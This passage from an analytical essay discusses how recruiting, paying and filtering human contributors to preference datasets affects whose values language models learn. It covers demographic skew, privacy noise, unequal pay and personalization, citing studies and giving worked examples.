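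According to *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), PRISM's organisers recruited people from 75 countries through Prolific. In Britain and the United States, they matched samples of 300 to the census by age, gender and ethnicity. Elsewhere they ran 33 separate national studies, with equal numbers of men and women where possible. The sample still leans towards white, Western and English-speaking people. *PLURAL* (2026), a newer dataset about values in several countries, criticises PRISM for this skew and for having too few people in each country to train a model for that country. *PLURAL* has about 18,000 records each for India and Brazil.

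Community Alignment covers the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Its contributors earned between $28 and $90 an hour, depending on their country and education. Because the rates weren't assigned at random, the data can't show who would have declined to contribute at a lower rate.

Zhang and colleagues also found that recruiting the right people isn't enough if the answers they compare are too similar. They asked 15,000 people, in nationally representative samples from the five countries, to choose among answers that reflected different values. They then had 21 language models answer the same prompts in English. The models' answers covered the values of only 41 percent of the people. For instance, if a model writes four secular replies to a grieving user, contributors who would prefer a religious reply can't show that preference, whatever the developer pays them.

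Asking a model for four answers "that represent diverse values" raised the proportion of sets with at least one answer reflecting traditional values from 15 to 60 percent. Models trained to favour particular values beat the originals in roughly 70 to 90 percent of comparisons, up from little better than chance. Because an AI judge made the choices, the experiment shows what a model can learn from the answers but not what real contributors would teach it.

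Developers also remove contributors who seem unreliable after recruiting them. When Ghafouri and colleagues dropped the most inconsistent labellers, average ratings moved by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. The inconsistency skewed ratings in one direction, so a filter meant to improve quality can also change whose views remain.

### How much backgrounds change the model

The price offered for preference data affects which values are learned only if the people who turn down the offer would have chosen differently from those who accept. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rate answers to prompts about gender in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*. Men rated the answers 18 percent less toxic than women did. Conservatives rated them 27 percent more emotionally aware than liberals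 did, and Black participants rated them 44 percent more emotionally aware than white participants did. These figures come from an ordinal regression, so they probably describe differences in odds, not in average scores.

The researchers then trained seven models on ratings from one group at a time. Models trained on liberals' ratings scored about five percentage points higher for emotional awareness than those trained on conservatives' ratings, and models trained on women's ratings scored about 3.5 points lower for toxicity than those trained on men's. These differences are real but modest for a topic that was likely to divide people. The method of combining ratings mattered more. Averaging the ratings of each answer reduced toxicity by 23 points, while majority voting reduced it by 16.

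Members of the same group also disagreed a lot. Agreement about toxicity within each group was between 0.33 and 0.44, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no more than chance. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) found even less difference between groups. Ten people judged each of its everyday scenarios, and all the demographic groups it recorded favoured the various traits about equally often. How much a skewed sample matters seems to depend on the question. It probably matters little for how to phrase an apology, and more for whether to tell a boss about antidepressants.

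Sana, Wu and Wells (2026), in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, tested whether a more representative mix of contributors produces a better model. They drew a panel from PRISM's 1,394 usable contributors to match American adults on seven traits, including religion, education and age. The largest panel that met all the quotas had 145 people, so they left out nine tenths of the contributors. They also tried keeping everyone and weighting each person by their chance of selection in a fair lottery over such panels.

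They trained Llama models on each version. GPT-5.2 then ranked the models' answers by how well they followed 75 principles from about 1,000 broadly representative Americans. The largest model trained on the panel beat the one trained on everybody equally in 62 percent of comparisons, while the one trained on the weighted version did so in only 52 percent.

The smaller figure is probably the better guide to what representativeness achieved. Sana and colleagues prove that the weighted version trains towards the average of all the panels the lottery could draw, so better demographics can't explain why one panel did so much better. That panel may have been lucky. The model was also trained on that panel's small dataset about 20 times, compared with twice for the full one, although training for fewer steps left the ranking unchanged. And although the panel was selected to match Americans, only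 56 of its 145 members came from the United States.

### How privacy noise hides small groups

Privacy protection makes it harder to learn what small groups prefer. Suppose the $3 offer came with central differential privacy at ε = 0.1, and the developer wants a separate estimate for each group. He adds noise averaging 10 votes in size to each count. This shifts the share who prefer X by an average of 1.7 percentage points among the 600 untreated contributors and 17 points among the 60 treated contributors, because the treated group is a tenth as large.

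Weighting can also give the least privacy to treated contributors, who mind disclosure most. A treated contributor's choice changes the weighted total by 3.33, and an untreated contributor's changes it by 1.33. If the developer adds the same noise to the total, the treated person's ε is 2.5 times as large. Paying treated people $7.50 avoids this, because everyone then has the same weight.

The cap that DP-SGD puts on each record's influence can make the model underestimate a minority's share even without the noise. Suppose all 1,000 people contribute. In ordinary training, each person pushes the score gap in proportion to how badly the model predicts her choice. The scores settle when the model gives X a 40 percent chance, because the 400 people who prefer X then push with a strength of 0.6 each, which balances the 600 others pushing with 0.4 each. If the developer caps the strength at 0.5,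 the 400 can push with a total of only 200, so the two sides balance when the model gives X a 33 percent chance. The user-level method tested on Reddit summaries, described earlier, also leaves out people whose updates lie far from the rest.

Stronger protection can nonetheless reduce selection bias, because it lowers the cost of taking part. If costs are v times ε, cutting ε from 0.1 to 0.03 lowers the highest cost from $10 to $3. All 1,000 people then accept $3, and the bias disappears. The noise averages 33 votes, or 3.3 percentage points of the overall share. With 10,000 people, the noise would fall to 0.33 points, while a flat $3 payment at ε = 0.1 would still leave a bias of 5.5 points. A large developer would therefore do better to buy less privacy from everyone than to pay reluctant people high prices. This works less well for people who dislike disclosure for its own sake, like some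 in Tesary Lin's experiment.

### Equal work and unequal pay

Under the offer of $3 or $7.50, one person earns two and a half times as much for her privacy as another who does the same comparison. The usual defence is that she gives up more. Equal pay for unequal losses isn't obviously fairer, and at a flat $3 most treated people stay out and get nothing.

But the higher price is based on a person's group rather than their actual loss. A treated woman who doesn't mind disclosure gets $7.50, while an untreated man with a cost of $3.50 gets no offer he would accept. Untreated people would also have a reason to claim they had been treated, and checking would require medical records. A payment of $7.50 on someone's statement would reveal that they had been treated to anyone who knew the rates. Many countries also restrict by law paying people differently because of their health or religion.

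Contractors already receive unequal pay for equal work. Community Alignment's top rate was more than three times its lowest, and Outlier pays more in richer countries. These differences probably follow local wages and qualifications. They don't compensate anyone for lost privacy, and a contributor in a country where an unpopular opinion is dangerous may well be paid a low rate.

A developer can avoid unequal prices by offering the same $10 to people chosen at random. Recruiting 600 untreated and 150 treated contributors this way would cost about $7,500, compared with $2,925 at unequal prices. For a few sensitive topics, that seems a reasonable price for not having to sort people by their medical history, and stronger privacy protection would lower it.

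### Representative of whom?

Whether contributors should mirror the public depends on what the developer wants from them. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) distinguishes three roles. Contributors may extend the developer's own judgment, as when they apply detailed instructions about tone. They may supply evidence, for example about what users find helpful. Or they may have the authority to decide how the model should behave. Representativeness matters most in the last role, because contributors can claim to decide on the public's behalf only if they resemble the public. When they are extending the developer's judgment, training and care matter more than a balanced sample.

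The right population to sample for evidence may be the people who ask the question rather than the public. Suppose 70 percent of the people who ask a chatbot about telling their boss have had treatment themselves. Then 65 percent of those asking prefer answer X, although only 40 percent of the 1,000 do. A sample representative of the public would lead the developer to train the model towards the answer that most people asking like less. The developer should weight the groups by how often they ask, at least on questions where the answer mainly affects the person asking.

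Demographic quotas are also a rough substitute for a range of opinions. Members of the same group in Ali and colleagues' study agreed little with one another, so a panel can have the right number of conservatives and still miss many conservative views. To learn what a small group thinks, a developer usually needs to recruit more of its members than a representative sample would contain, and can then reduce their weight in the overall average.

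A model that learns the average preference correctly still doesn't suit the minority. A reward model that correctly learns the 40 percent will score X lower for everyone, including the treated people, most of whom prefer X. One response is to train the model to adapt to each user. Kirk and colleagues brought back 530 of PRISM's contributors two years later and had them talk to four models without knowing which was which. The contributors preferred a model tuned to their own earlier choices to a generic one, but the personalized model did only slightly better than one tuned on everyone's choices together. The original contributors had typically supplied only about 19 comparisons each, so more data might widen the gap. But a developer collecting that data would have to keep a long record of each person's choices linked to her identity, and the people whose preferences differ most from the average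 would have the most to lose from that.
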